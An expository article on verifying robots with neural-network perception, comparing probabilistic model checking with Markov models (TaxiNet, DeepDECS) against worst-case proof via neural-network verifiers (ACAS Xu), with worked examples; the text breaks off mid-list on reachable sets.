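# Verifying robots with learned components: Markov models, worst-case proofs and the limits of uncertainty estimates

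## What it means to verify a robot that learns

Engineers verify a robot by trying to show, through mathematical argument as well as trials, that it behaves as its designers require. The field developed around machines whose software people had written line by line. Many robots now contain learned components, usually neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training data and not from written rules. A driverless car uses one to find obstacles in a camera image, and newer robot arms use one to turn images and an instruction directly into movements. Nobody can list in advance the errors such a component will make, and engineers disagree about what would show that a robot built on it is safe.

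### The closed loop

One plain case carries most of the ideas. A car approaches a stationary obstacle, a camera films the road, a neural network reports whether something is in the way, and a controller brakes on that report. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, use this car as their test system and write it as four maps, each of which takes the output of another:

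- Sensing, y = g(x, noise). The true state x (the distance to the obstacle and the speed), together with random disturbance, produces an image y.
- Perception, z = h(y). The network turns the image into a report z: 1 for an obstacle, 0 for none.
- Control, u = c(z). A braking rule turns the report into a command u.
- Dynamics, x′ = f(x, u). Physics turns the present state and the command into the next state x′.

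The next state determines the next image, and the cycle starts again. Engineers call this a closed loop. *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same four parts to describe an aircraft that taxis by camera. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) uses them to describe a small racing car with a laser scanner.

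The loop matters because the network's accuracy on single images does not settle whether the car is safe. Cleaveland and colleagues use a starting point in which the car is 50 metres from the obstacle and travelling at 20 metres per second. If full braking slows it by 8 metres per second every second, it needs 25 metres to stop. They also want it to stay more than 5 metres from the obstacle, so full braking has to begin at 30 metres, one second after the start. At ten images a second, the network has about ten chances to detect the obstacle in that time. A single miss uses up only two of the 20 metres available before braking must begin, but ten misses in a row use up all of them. Isolated misses are common enough to have a name. *Albireo* (2026), a paper on object detection in video, calls it "detector flicker" when a visible object found in one frame is missed in the next because of blur,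 a change of light or partial occlusion.

According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*, the US road-safety regulator opened an investigation in May 2026 after 16 crashes. The regulator cited behaviours including failing to stop for stopped vehicles and striking stationary objects that partly blocked the lane. Any of the four maps could be at fault in such a crash. *Safe AI* (2022), which also uses emergency braking as its running example, mentions missed detection, misclassification and imprecise models of the surroundings as possible causes.

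### Two pairs of words

Safety means that nothing harmful happens, and reliability means that the task gets done. A car that brakes for every shadow will avoid obstacles but may never reach its destination. A single error probability can cover both kinds of failure. Watson and colleagues, for example, count it as an "error" when their racing car hits the edge of the track and also when it fails to finish a stretch within a time limit. That is a sensible choice for a race, but anyone reading a computed error probability needs to know which failures it includes.

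Verification means checking whether a model of the robot meets a stated property, while validation means checking whether the model fits the world. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes the standard verification procedure. The engineer supplies a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property, and a verifier returns yes or no, typically with a counterexample when the answer is no. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) writes this as E, M ⊨ P, meaning that system M satisfies property P in environment E. The proof applies only to E and M. If E contains only dry asphalt, even a flawless proof doesn't establish that the property holds on a wet road, and rechecking the proof won't reveal the omission.

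Sources use the terms "verification" and "validation" differently. Pullum, in *Verification and Validation of Systems in Which AI is a Key Element*, a page from a systems-engineering handbook, says the high-level definitions don't change when a system contains AI. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, use "safety validation" for the search for failures in simulation. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, call that kind of search "falsification" and distinguish it from verification, because a search that finds no failures doesn't prove there are none.

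### Why a network resists ordinary verification

A verifier needs a property to check, but nobody can write one down for perception. Seshia and colleagues ask what the specification would be for a module that tells humans from other objects. No known formula over pixel values is true of exactly those images that contain a person. They propose specifying the behaviour of the whole vehicle instead, for instance that it keeps a minimum distance from every object while it moves. Engineers can state that property precisely without mentioning a network. But a proof that the vehicle satisfies it must still either analyse the network or find a way to avoid analysing it.

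A braking car that relies on a camera is hard to verify because the images and the network that processes them are so large. The car's state is just two numbers, distance and speed, but a modest colour image of 640 by 480 pixels is 921,600 numbers. Mitra and colleagues note that the network can have billions of parameters, which rules out formal verification for most realistic state-of-the-art networks. Modelling how a state produces an image is no easier, since the same distance and speed can produce endlessly many images, depending on the weather, the sun and the paint on the obstacle. For a car in rush-hour traffic, Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone could even name all the variables of the environment. Hardware and software engineers usually deal with an uncertain environment by letting it do more in the model than it can in reality, so that the proof errs on the safe side. Here,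 Seshia and colleagues expect this approach to produce so many spurious failures that verification becomes useless.

Learned components can also be sensitive to changes in lighting and weather. Watson and colleagues measured the accuracy of TaxiNet, a Boeing network that estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway from camera images. The network got the heading right in 91.25% of bright images and 53.87% of dark ones. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) describes how road-object detectors trained only on clear daytime scenes performed in fog, rain, snow and at night. They still detected cars fairly well but did much worse with buses and trucks.

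The camera's position seems to affect a robot arm's performance more than the lighting does. *M-WAM* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) raised the cameras of a simulated robot by five centimetres, and the success rates of four existing policies (a policy is the program that chooses the robot's movements) fell by 39 to 57 percentage points. Reducing image brightness to 0.3 of its normal value lowered the same policies' success rates by only 7 to 12 points. *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) changed the scene in the middle of a task for fourteen policies and found that moved targets and disturbed cameras or sensors generally hurt performance most, and changes in lighting hurt it less. In the tests of *RoboLab* (2026), policies succeeded 90–100% of the time across large changes in lighting, but success often required the wrist camera to stay close to its normal position. However, the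 policy that Wu and colleagues trained themselves lost under 7 points when the cameras moved. A designer cannot tell which small changes a given network will tolerate without measuring their effects.

### Chance and ignorance

Suppose the braking network finds the obstacle in 95 of 100 test images. Even someone who knew the true detection rate could not predict whether the network would find the obstacle in the next image, because glare and sensor noise vary from frame to frame. This is aleatoric uncertainty. The true rate is also unknown, and might well be 90% or 98%. This is epistemic uncertainty. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) traces the two terms to the Latin *alea*, dice, and the Greek for knowledge. The usual way to tell them apart is to ask whether more data helps. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement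 Learning and Planning* (2023) explains that data reduces ignorance but not inherent variability. With 9,500 detections in 10,000 images, the engineer would know the rate about ten times more precisely, but the network would still miss about one image in twenty.

This distinction depends on the model one has chosen. A coin toss, for example, counts as chance only until somebody knows the coin's exact physical state. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) finds contradictions in how machine-learning researchers use the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic". *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that a class of uncertainty fits neither description: it is not chance, and no amount of data from ordinary deployment reduces it, but a single observation obtained in another way removes it. A similar case on the road would be a type of obstacle that never appears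 on the routes where the car records its data. More recordings from those routes will not show whether the network can detect the obstacle, but one staged test may.

This distinction matters in practice for verification because an engineer who writes the single number 0.95 into a model represents chance but not ignorance about the true probability. Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023) argue in *Decision-making under uncertainty* that standard Markov models capture aleatoric uncertainty well enough but do not robustly account for epistemic uncertainty.

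### Markov models, properties and soundness

A Markov chain is a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them, which depend only on the current state. The braking case can be reduced to four states: far, near, stopped and collision. At each step the network either detects the obstacle and the car stops, or misses it and the car moves one state closer. In this example, the chance of a miss is 0.2 when far and 0.1 when near (invented numbers; in practice they come from counts of the network's errors on test data). Starting from far, a collision takes two misses, so its probability is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. This calculation assumes that the chance of the second miss doesn't depend on what caused the first. If fog caused the first miss, it probably makes the second more likely, but the chain doesn't account for this unless the modeller includes fog in the state.

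A Markov decision process, or MDP, adds choices. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2022) illustrates this with a robot on a small grid. In one square the robot can try to move east or southeast, and if it tries east, it succeeds with probability 0.6 and stays put with probability 0.4. The controller makes that choice, but an MDP can also give choices to an adversary, who represents whatever the engineer does not control. In the braking case, an adversary could choose the light at each step, either clear, with the miss rates above, or low sun, with miss rates of 0.5 and 0.4. The chance of collision would then range from 0.02 to 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, depending on the adversary's choices, and an engineer who wants a guarantee has to quote the larger figure.

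Properties are written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of states, with operators such as "always" (G) and "eventually" (F). "Never reach a collision state within N steps" becomes G≤N ¬collision. A property can also include a probability bound, so P≥0.95 [G≤2 ¬collision] requires the car to avoid collision for two steps with probability at least 0.95. The chain above satisfies this property, with probability 0.98, but the MDP does not, because the adversary can lower the probability to 0.80. The same notation can express reliability. One of the grid-robot properties of Kwiatkowska and colleagues, P≥0.8 [F≤10 goal], requires the robot to reach its goal within ten steps with probability at least 0.8, whatever choices it makes.

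A method is sound if it never declares a system safe when the method's stated assumptions allow a failure or, where the property sets a limit on probability, allow the system to violate that limit. In the clear-light example, if the engineer knows only that the miss rate when near lies between 0.1 and 0.3, a method that takes the midpoint computes 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 and passes the car against a limit of 0.05. That method is unsound because the assumptions allow a rate of 0.3, which gives 0.06, so a sound method has to fail the car. Cleaveland and colleagues require that the lowest probability of safety computed from the model not exceed the real system's probability of safety. Interval Markov models, in which each probability is a range, are meant to make this possible. Approximation in the calculation can also make a method unsound. Value iteration, the most common algorithm for MDPs, computes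 successive approximations of the answer, and Kwiatkowska and colleagues point to variants that guarantee how accurate the result is.

A sound method guarantees its result only if the model's assumptions hold. If the real miss rate when near is 0.5 and the model assumes a different rate, the result is correct for the model but doesn't apply to the real car, and the fault lies in validation.

### What the dispute is about

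Probabilistic model checking, which computes probabilities in Markov models, is itself a formal method, so the argument is not between Markov models and formal methods, as people sometimes describe it. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) defines the method as "a technique for the formal verification of stochastic systems" and traces it to work in the 1980s on the correctness of randomised algorithms. Given the chain, the figure 0.02 is as much a theorem as any yes-or-no result.

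Worst-case verification, by contrast, uses no probabilities. It proves that a property holds for every input or disturbance in a stated set. If the network in the four-state car can give any output, it can miss the obstacle twice in a row and the car will hit it, so the car can't be proved safe. The engineer therefore has to restrict the network's errors, for example by assuming that it never misses twice in a row. Under that assumption, a collision is impossible.

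Both calculations are correct, but they rest on different assumptions. The 2% figure assumes that the network will miss as often on the road as it does in the model, while the impossibility result assumes that the car will never meet conditions in which the network misses twice in a row. The disagreement is over which assumption anyone can justify for a real camera on a real road.

There are four main positions. Advocates of Markov models argue for measuring how often perception errors occur and using those frequencies to compute the probability that the whole system fails. Advocates of worst-case proof reply that a measured frequency does not rule out any failure, and that a safety claim should cover every input the designer has declared possible. A third group also uses probabilities but puts bounds on each one to account for what the test data leave unknown. A fourth group holds that calculations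 made before deployment cannot bound the real risk without evidence from operation and a runtime safeguard, which is a monitor or backup controller that can override the network while the robot is working.

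## The case for Markov models: computing the chance of failure

Advocates of Markov models assume that a perception network will make mistakes. In *DeepDECS*, the project page for their method of designing robot controllers, Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues write that "no DNN [deep neural network] is perfect". Advocates want to know how often the mistakes lead to harm. Many don't, such as a single missed image at 50 metres in the braking example.

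On this view, other kinds of verification don't answer the question. Long-established methods for checking software don't work on neural networks, and methods designed for networks mostly check whether a small change to an input can change the output. Neither provides guarantees for the controller of a complete system, according to the University of York's announcement of the same method, *Demonstrator project publishes new method for assuring safety of autonomous systems*. Safety engineers are also used to computing a probability for the whole system. Kwiatkowska and colleagues note in their 2025 overview that technical standards already set acceptable failure probabilities or rates for safety-critical systems, and that an early study used probabilistic model checking to compare two airbag designs against such standards.

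### Three looks at an obstacle

Suppose a robot gets three looks at an obstacle as it approaches. It misses the obstacle with probability 0.1 at each look, whatever happened at the others. It stops as soon as it detects the obstacle, and it collides if it misses all three times. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the probability of an eventual collision just before the first, second and third look. Then:

- x₃ = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0
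- x₂ = 0.1 × x₃ + 0.9 × 0
- x₁ = 0.1 × x₂ + 0.9 × 0

The 1 in the first line is the probability of collision after a third miss, and the zeros are the probability of collision after a detection. Solving from the top gives x₃ = 0.1, x₂ = 0.01 and x₁ = 0.001, or one collision in a thousand approaches.

These are reachability equations, and every Markov chain has a set of them. The unknown x_s is the probability of reaching the bad states from state s. It equals 1 if s is already bad and 0 if no path leads from s to a bad state. Otherwise it is the average of the values of the possible next states, weighted by the probability of moving to each:

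x_s = Σ P(s, s′) · x_s′, summed over all next states s′.

The same calculation can also find the highest miss rate a designer can accept. If the miss rate is m, the probability of collision is m³. A designer who will accept one collision in 10,000 approaches therefore needs a network that misses at most 4.6% of the time.

In this example, multiplying the three miss rates would have given the same answer, because the robot never returns to an earlier state. Many robots do. Fan and Lin (2025), in *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance*, model a robot that may meet another robot before each move. The other robot is nearby with probability 0.8, and if it is nearby, the two are on a collision course with probability 0.25. A network predicts whether they will collide. In tests it recognised 200 of 210 collision courses and 2,000 of 2,290 safe ones. The robot moves if the network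 predicts no collision, and otherwise waits and looks again. If v is the probability of completing the move safely, then v appears on both sides of the equation, because waiting returns the robot to the start:

v = 0.2 + 0.8 × [0.75 × (0.873 + 0.127v) + 0.25 × 0.952v]

This simplifies to v = 0.7240 + 0.2665v, so v = 0.987.

Fan and Lin report 93.51%, not 98.7%. Their inputs give exactly 93.51% if the chain also counts a collision whenever the robot waits for an oncoming robot, looks again, finds it gone and drives on. That would happen if the variable for "on a collision course" kept its old value after the other robot had left. If this is a mistake, it makes the robot look less safe than it is. But a model checker solves whatever chain it is given, so it would not have detected a mistake that made the robot look safer either.

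### From three equations to billions

Model checkers automate this work. The best known are PRISM, which Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker develop, and Storm. The engineer describes the system in a small programming language, as a set of modules whose variables change with stated probabilities. The tool then builds the states and sets up one equation for each. It can solve the equations directly, as a linear system, or by value iteration, which starts with a guess and repeatedly puts the latest values into the right-hand side of each equation. For the waiting robot, value iteration starting from v = 0 gives 0.724, 0.917, 0.968 and 0.982, and converges to 0.987.

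Stopping early here makes the robot look slightly less safe than the model implies. If the unknown is instead the probability of a collision, iterating upwards from zero and stopping early understates the danger. Variants of value iteration with guaranteed accuracy therefore matter for safety.

The number of states grows quickly because each new variable multiplies it. The tool can still handle some large models if their structure repeats, because it can store a repeated pattern once. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe a study of the Bluetooth protocol in which researchers built and analysed chains with more than 10¹⁰ states.

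In an MDP, each equation takes the maximum or minimum over the available actions. When an adversary chooses the light for the braking car, the equations become x_near = max(0.1, 0.4) = 0.4 and x_far = max(0.2, 0.5) × x_near = 0.20. Taking the minimum in both equations instead gives x_far = 0.02. Kwiatkowska and colleagues list two standard ways to find such values besides value iteration. Linear programming turns the equations into inequalities and finds the tightest solution, while policy iteration starts with any strategy and improves it until no change helps.

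If the robot's controller makes the choices, we can use the same calculation to design it. The query Pmax=? [¬hazard U goal] computes the highest probability of reaching the goal without first entering a hazard, and the tool returns a strategy that achieves it. For simple goals such as reaching a target, the best strategy needs neither memory nor random choices, so it can be a table with one action for each state.

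### An aircraft that taxis by camera

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu et al., 2023) extends this analysis to a system with a camera, using TaxiNet, Boeing's neural network for taxiing aircraft. From a camera image, TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line (the cross-track error) and the angle between the aircraft and that line (the heading error). The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and within 35 degrees of its direction.

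The researchers first made the problem finite. They divided the cross-track error into five bands, each 3.2 metres wide, and the heading error into three: left, straight and right. An extra value, −1, stands for leaving the permitted range. They then replaced the camera and the network together with a perception abstraction, which gives, for each true state, the probability of each possible estimate. They obtained these probabilities from a confusion matrix for 11,108 test images. For heading, the counts and the resulting probabilities were:

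| True heading | Reported straight | Reported left | Reported right | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 (0.675) | 2,139 (0.304) | 148 (0.021) | 7,035 |
| Left | 91 (0.043) | 2,010 (0.957) | 0 (0) | 2,101 |
| Right | 744 (0.377) | 211 (0.107) | 1,017 (0.516) | 1,972 |

Each probability is a count divided by the total for its row. For example, the network's output was "straight" for 4,748 of the 7,035 images in which the aircraft was pointing straight ahead, so the probability is 4,748/7,035 = 0.675. The calculation doesn't use the network's internal structure, so a network with a thousand times as many parameters would still give a table of three rows and three columns.

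The table shows that TaxiNet is good at recognising a left heading and poor at recognising a right one, a difference hidden by its overall accuracy of 70%. The researchers suggest that the camera's position may be the cause. TaxiNet classified 211 images as "left" when the aircraft was heading right. A controller that acts on this error will steer the aircraft further to the right.

Next, the researchers combined the abstraction with discrete models of the controller and the aircraft's motion. In each step of the resulting chain, an estimate is drawn at random, using the table's probabilities for the true state. The controller chooses a command based on the estimate, and the command and the true state determine the next true state. The probability of moving from s to s′ is therefore the total probability of all the estimates that would lead the controller to make that move. The chain can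 therefore track how an error affects later steps. For example, an aircraft pointing straight ahead has a 0.304 chance of being reported as heading left. If the controller then steers right to correct this, the aircraft may end up heading right, where the network's estimate is correct only about half the time.

PRISM then computed two probabilities for an aircraft that starts on the centre line, pointing straight ahead:

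- P=? [F cte = −1], the probability of eventually straying more than 8 metres from the centre line;
- P=? [F he = −1], the probability of eventually turning more than 35 degrees away from it.

The model limits the aircraft to at most N steps, where N is a constant. The researchers considered a small N sufficient because the system steers only between one waypoint and the next.

### Adding a guard

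Păsăreanu and colleagues also analysed a second version of the system, with a runtime guard that rejects images the network is likely to misread. From the network, they extracted rules that link the activity of certain neurons to errors of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. If an image triggers a rule, the system reads the camera again, and after a set number of consecutive rejections it stops and hands control to a fail-safe such as the pilot. Of the 11,108 images, 9,125 (82.1%) passed the guard, and the researchers built new confusion matrices from those images alone.

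They plotted the resulting error probabilities as curves and gave no figures for them, but rerunning the published chains gives approximately these values:

| Failure | Steps | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 8 metres off | 4 | 0.009 | 0.004 |
| More than 35 degrees off | 4 | 0.017 | 0.008 |
| More than 8 metres off | 30 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| More than 35 degrees off | 30 | 0.26 | 0.13 |

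The guard roughly halves most of these probabilities, but it still leaves a one-in-seven chance of straying too far from the centre line within 30 steps, which nobody would accept. But TaxiNet was an experimental system at an early stage, and the industrial partner cared more about the trends than the exact probabilities. The partner began retraining the network based on the confusion matrices.

The calculated probability of handing over to the fail-safe was very small, but it may be too low because the model treats repeated readings as independent. Each new reading passes with probability 0.821, regardless of why the previous one failed, so the probability of three failures in a row is 0.179³, or about 0.006. If the cause is sun on the lens, though, the next image will probably fail too. The model's error would be on the side of caution about collisions, because the system hands over control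 after repeated failures, but the pilot would have to take over more often than the model predicts.

### How far to trust the numbers

With the guard in place, PRISM took less than 0.1 seconds on a laptop to compute the probability of straying from the centre line within 30 steps. However, the entries in the confusion matrix are only estimates, and Păsăreanu and colleagues warn that they could differ from the true probabilities by any amount. They therefore also used FACT, a tool that takes the counts behind those estimates and returns a confidence interval for the final probability. FACT could not get past four steps within a two-hour limit, because it has to treat every estimated probability as an unknown, and the formula relating these unknowns to the answer grows with each step. A newer tool was meant to solve this problem, but the researchers found it too immature for their models.

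Both kinds of result depend on the assumption that the test images are independent draws from the same fixed distribution that the aircraft will meet in operation. The researchers acknowledge this and call relaxing the assumption "a challenging but important task". TaxiNet's accuracy differs between bright and dark images, so the results could change considerably if the lighting in operation differs from that in the test images. The chain also draws a fresh estimate at every step, as the three-look robot does, so it does not account for common causes that make a run of errors more likely.

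The second assumption, made for convenience, was that errors in position and heading are independent. The researchers built a separate confusion matrix for each, though they note that a joint matrix would be more precise. Watson and colleagues later published part of a joint matrix, and it shows that the errors are not independent. When the aircraft was on the centre line and pointing straight ahead, in bright light, the network placed it on the centre line in 1,038 images and got the heading wrong in 74 of them (7%). When the aircraft was off to one side but still pointing straight ahead, the network wrongly placed it on the centre line in 87 images and got the heading wrong in 42 of them (48%). If the errors were independent, the two percentages should be about equal, because the true heading was the same in both cases. The aircraft may be more or less likely to fail than the separate matrices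 imply, depending on how the controller combines the two estimates.

The third problem is the zero in the heading table. The network did not report "right" for any of the 2,101 images in which the aircraft was heading left, so the PRISM model gives this error a probability of zero, even though mistaking left for right can make a controller steer the wrong way. The interval analysis also leaves the error out, as it does every transition the researchers did not observe. But if the true error rate were p, the chance of seeing no errors in 2,101 independent images would be (1 − p)²¹⁰¹, which is still 5% when p is 0.0014. At 95% confidence, the data are therefore compatible with any rate up to about 0.0014. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that a formal proof could show such errors to be impossible. Without that proof, an interval model would give this error a range of probabilities above zero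 instead of leaving it out.

The models also place an aircraft 1.5 metres from the centre line in the same band as one exactly on it, and their discrete version of the aircraft's motion only approximates the real motion. The researchers planned to check the models against simulations in later work.

Păsăreanu answers several of these objections in the lecture slides *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*. Păsăreanu proposes further runtime guards for images that are unlike the test data or have been altered to fool the network, and sampling that deliberately covers unusual cases to account for rare events. If the test data are not representative, Păsăreanu replies that the result is an average-case analysis and that the system should be safe "at least in this average case". This is a good reason to run the analysis, since a system that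 fails it needs more work, but a weaker reason to trust a system that passes. Păsăreanu also suggests leaving the perception probabilities as unknowns and calculating which values would make the system safe, as with the 4.6% limit for the three-look robot. That removes the test data from the calculation, although somebody still has to show that the network meets the limit. The slides also include a worst-case analysis of TaxiNet, so researchers can use both methods.

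### Designing a controller around the errors

An engineer who knows how often a network errs can use those error rates to choose the robot's controller, as well as to calculate the consequences of the errors. *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2024) presents DeepDECS, a method that does this with confusion matrices. It starts with a Markov chain that models the robot with perfect perception and leaves the controller's decisions open. It then adds the network's errors to the chain and searches for decisions that meet the requirements.

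DeepDECS also shows the controller how far to trust each of the network's outputs, by running one or more checks on every input while the robot is working. One check tests whether the network's confidence in its answer, after correction, is at least 0.8. Another tries to prove that every input within a small distance of the current one would get the same answer. If it succeeds, DeepDECS uses this worst-case proof about a single input as evidence that the answer is probably right. Each combination of check results has its own confusion matrix.

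In the first case study, a simulated robot travels between waypoints and may meet another moving agent. The network recognised 91% of collision courses but only 78% of safe ones. The confidence check accepted 28,843 of the 49,000 test cases. The network recognised 95% of the safe courses among the accepted cases but only 50% among the rejected ones, which is no better than chance. A controller that uses the check can therefore drive on after an accepted "safe" and be more careful after a rejected one.

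Calinescu and colleagues required a collision-free journey with probability at least 0.9 and looked for the best compromises between safety and travel time. For each combination of prediction and check result, they varied the probability of waiting from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and they used PRISM to evaluate every candidate. With one check there are four probabilities to set, which makes 11⁴ = 14,641 candidates. The search took less than an hour on a laptop. Adding either check brought the controllers much closer to what perfect perception would allow, and using both helped a little more.

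In the second case study, a car drives itself but may ask the driver to take over. A network uses data such as eye movement and heart rate to classify the driver as attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive, and the controller decides which combination of light, sound and vibration to use as an alert. The data came from people in a driving simulator. The requirements limited both the expected risk and the expected nuisance to the driver over a 45-minute trip. There were too many possible controllers to try all of them, so a genetic algorithm searched for five hours on five processors.

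In both studies, the researchers also designed controllers on the assumption that the network was always right. The predicted performance of these controllers differed from their performance once the chain included the network's errors. In the driving study, none of them was even predicted to meet the requirements. This comparison is good evidence that ignoring perception errors leads to bad designs, but weaker evidence that the DeepDECS controllers are safe in the real world, because the researchers tested the method in simulation.

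Calinescu and colleagues also prove that if no controller with perfect perception can meet a requirement, no controller that relies on the network can meet it either, so an engineer can rule out a design before training anything. They also prove that adding a check can never make the best available controller worse. Even a check that is always wrong is useful, because the controller can do the opposite of what it indicates, and the controller can ignore a check that gives random results. But the proof assumes the probabilities in the matrices are correct. Each added check can double the number of matrices while the test set stays the same size, so each matrix is estimated from fewer cases. With enough checks, the controller could end up responding to chance patterns in the test data.

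The researchers call the uncertainty aleatory because a trained network no longer changes, so its errors can't be reduced. That is reasonable for the errors themselves, but the error rates are estimated from a finite test set, and uncertainty about those rates is epistemic. The researchers do acknowledge the larger risk that the test set may not represent the robot's surroundings, as when an outdoor vision system trained in summer has to work in snow. They write that the method may then produce controllers that violate the requirements, and they recommend monitoring the system and repeating the process with new data.

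### Robots that plan with MDPs

Some real robots already use probabilistic model checking to decide what to do next. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe a long-running project that placed mobile robots in offices and care homes. The control software repeatedly solved an MDP as the map of the building changed, balancing several objectives. In a more recent project, researchers used the same kind of method to plan the route of an autonomous underwater vehicle that collected data from a network of sensors. In a real-world trial, the resulting strategies outperformed hand-designed ones.

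A typical instruction for such a planner is to maximise the probability of inspecting three sensors in any order while avoiding a certain area. The planner returns a strategy and its probability of success, which a conventional route planner doesn't provide. If that probability is too low, the operator can change the task before the robot sets out. As with TaxiNet, the guarantee depends on how accurate the model's probabilities are, but a robot that travels the same corridors every day can keep measuring how often it gets through. The paper describes learned perception as a further challenge for the field and gives DeepDECS as an example of work on it.

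## The case for worst-case proof: excluding failure for every allowed input

The three-look robot collides once in a thousand approaches. If it makes 100 approaches a day, it will hit something about every ten days. When a collision could kill someone, advocates of worst-case proof don't accept even a rare failure. They want to show that no input in a declared set can lead to a collision.

They also object that an average describes typical conditions, so it gives no protection against an adversary, who does not pick inputs at random. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) notes that a barely perceptible change to an image can make a well-trained network misclassify it, and anyone who finds such a change can use it repeatedly. An average also doesn't help when low sun or a dirty sensor causes one error after another.

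A proof also needs no data on how often events occur. It could settle, for example, whether TaxiNet can ever mistake a left heading for a right one, a question that testing on 2,101 images could not settle. Manganaris and colleagues see formal methods as a way to hold learned policies strictly to their intended behaviour and make them harder to exploit.

These arguments are easiest to act on when a network takes only a few inputs, such as positions, speeds or distance readings, because an engineer can then write down the allowed inputs as a few ranges. This is much harder for camera images.

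### Bounding a network's output

Most of the networks in this field are built from neurons that compute a weighted sum of their inputs and then apply a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero: ReLU(c) = max(0, c). Take a network with two such neurons,

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1),

where x can be anything from 0 to 2. Suppose safety requires that y never exceed 1.5. Testing a thousand values of x would find no violation, but it would leave gaps between the values. Interval arithmetic covers all of them at once by computing with ranges:

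- ReLU(x) lies in [0, 2].
- x − 1 lies in [−1, 1], so ReLU(x − 1) lies in [0, 1].
- y therefore lies in [0 − 1, 2 − 0] = [−1, 2].

This range contains every possible output, but it is too wide to prove the property. An output of 2 would require x = 2 in the first neuron and x ≤ 1 in the second. Both neurons receive the same x, so that can't happen, but interval arithmetic discards this connection.

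One remedy is to split the inputs at x = 1, where the second neuron switches on. Between 0 and 1, the second neuron outputs 0, so y = x, which lies in [0, 1]. Between 1 and 2, both neurons are active and y = x − (x − 1) = 1. The true range is therefore [0, 1], and the property holds. The calculation also has to keep the terms in x so that they can cancel, because interval arithmetic on the second half gives [1, 2] − [0, 1] = [0, 2], which is still too wide.

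Linear bound propagation keeps these terms without splitting. If a neuron's input c can lie anywhere between a negative number l and a positive number u, the graph of ReLU has a bend in it, but it always lies between two straight lines. The upper line is u(c − l)/(u − l). The lower line is αc, where α can be any slope from 0 to 1. For the second neuron, l = −1, u = 1 and c = x − 1, so the upper line is x/2. Substituting the lines for the neuron gives:

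- y ≥ x − x/2 = x/2, which is never below 0.
- y ≤ x − α(x − 1), which is at most 2 if α = 0 and at most 1 if α = 1.

With the better slope, the method finds the exact range, [0, 1]. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which won the field's main competition in 2026, searches for the slopes that give the tightest bounds. The α in its name refers to this search.

In a larger network, each pair of lines adds some slack, and the final bounds may be too loose to prove anything. In that case, the verifier uses branch and bound. It picks a neuron that could be on or off, treats the two cases separately and computes new bounds for each. It drops every case in which the bounds prove the property and splits the rest again. It stops when no cases are left or when it finds an actual input that violates the property. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen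 and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best-performing tools combine linear bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound.

A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a violation. An incomplete verifier may also return "unknown", as interval arithmetic does in the example. Both kinds can be sound, since a verifier that returns "unknown" has not declared anything safe. Completeness can take a lot of computation, because a network with 300 neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations of neurons that are on and off. Tran and Xiang (2020), in *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems*, note that checking even simple properties of networks is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. They also describe other ways to organise the search. One gives each neuron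 a variable that is 0 or 1 and passes the problem to an optimiser. Another, the solver Reluplex, adapts the standard algorithm for linear programs to handle ReLU.

### ACAS Xu: one decision at a time

Reluplex became known for its analysis of ACAS Xu, a system that advises an aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. The system uses 45 small networks, each with 300 neurons. Each network takes five numbers that describe the two aircraft and scores five possible pieces of advice. The system issues the advice with the lowest score. A property might require that "clear of conflict" never get the lowest score when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

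There are ten such properties, four of them checked on all 45 networks, for a total of 186 problems. When researchers first tackled these problems, run times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools solved all 186 within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, proving the property in 139 cases and finding a violation in 47. Networks of this size were at the limit of what anyone could verify ten years ago, and verifying them is now routine.

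For each of the 47 violations, the tool returns a specific input for which the network breaks the rule, so an engineer can examine it and retrain the network. But the tool doesn't estimate how often an aircraft would meet that input. An advocate of Markov models would want to know this before deciding whether the violation matters. An advocate of proof would answer that the designer declared the input possible, and should either fix the network or justify removing the input from the set.

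### From one decision to a whole trajectory

A proof about one decision doesn't show that the aircraft stays safe, because each decision changes the situation in which the network makes the next one. Tran and Xiang point out that the properties of a closed loop concern the states of the physical system, so a verifier has to analyse the network and the physics together. The usual approach is to compute reachable sets:

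1. Start with a set that contains every possible initial state.
2. Bound the commands that the network can give for any state in this set.
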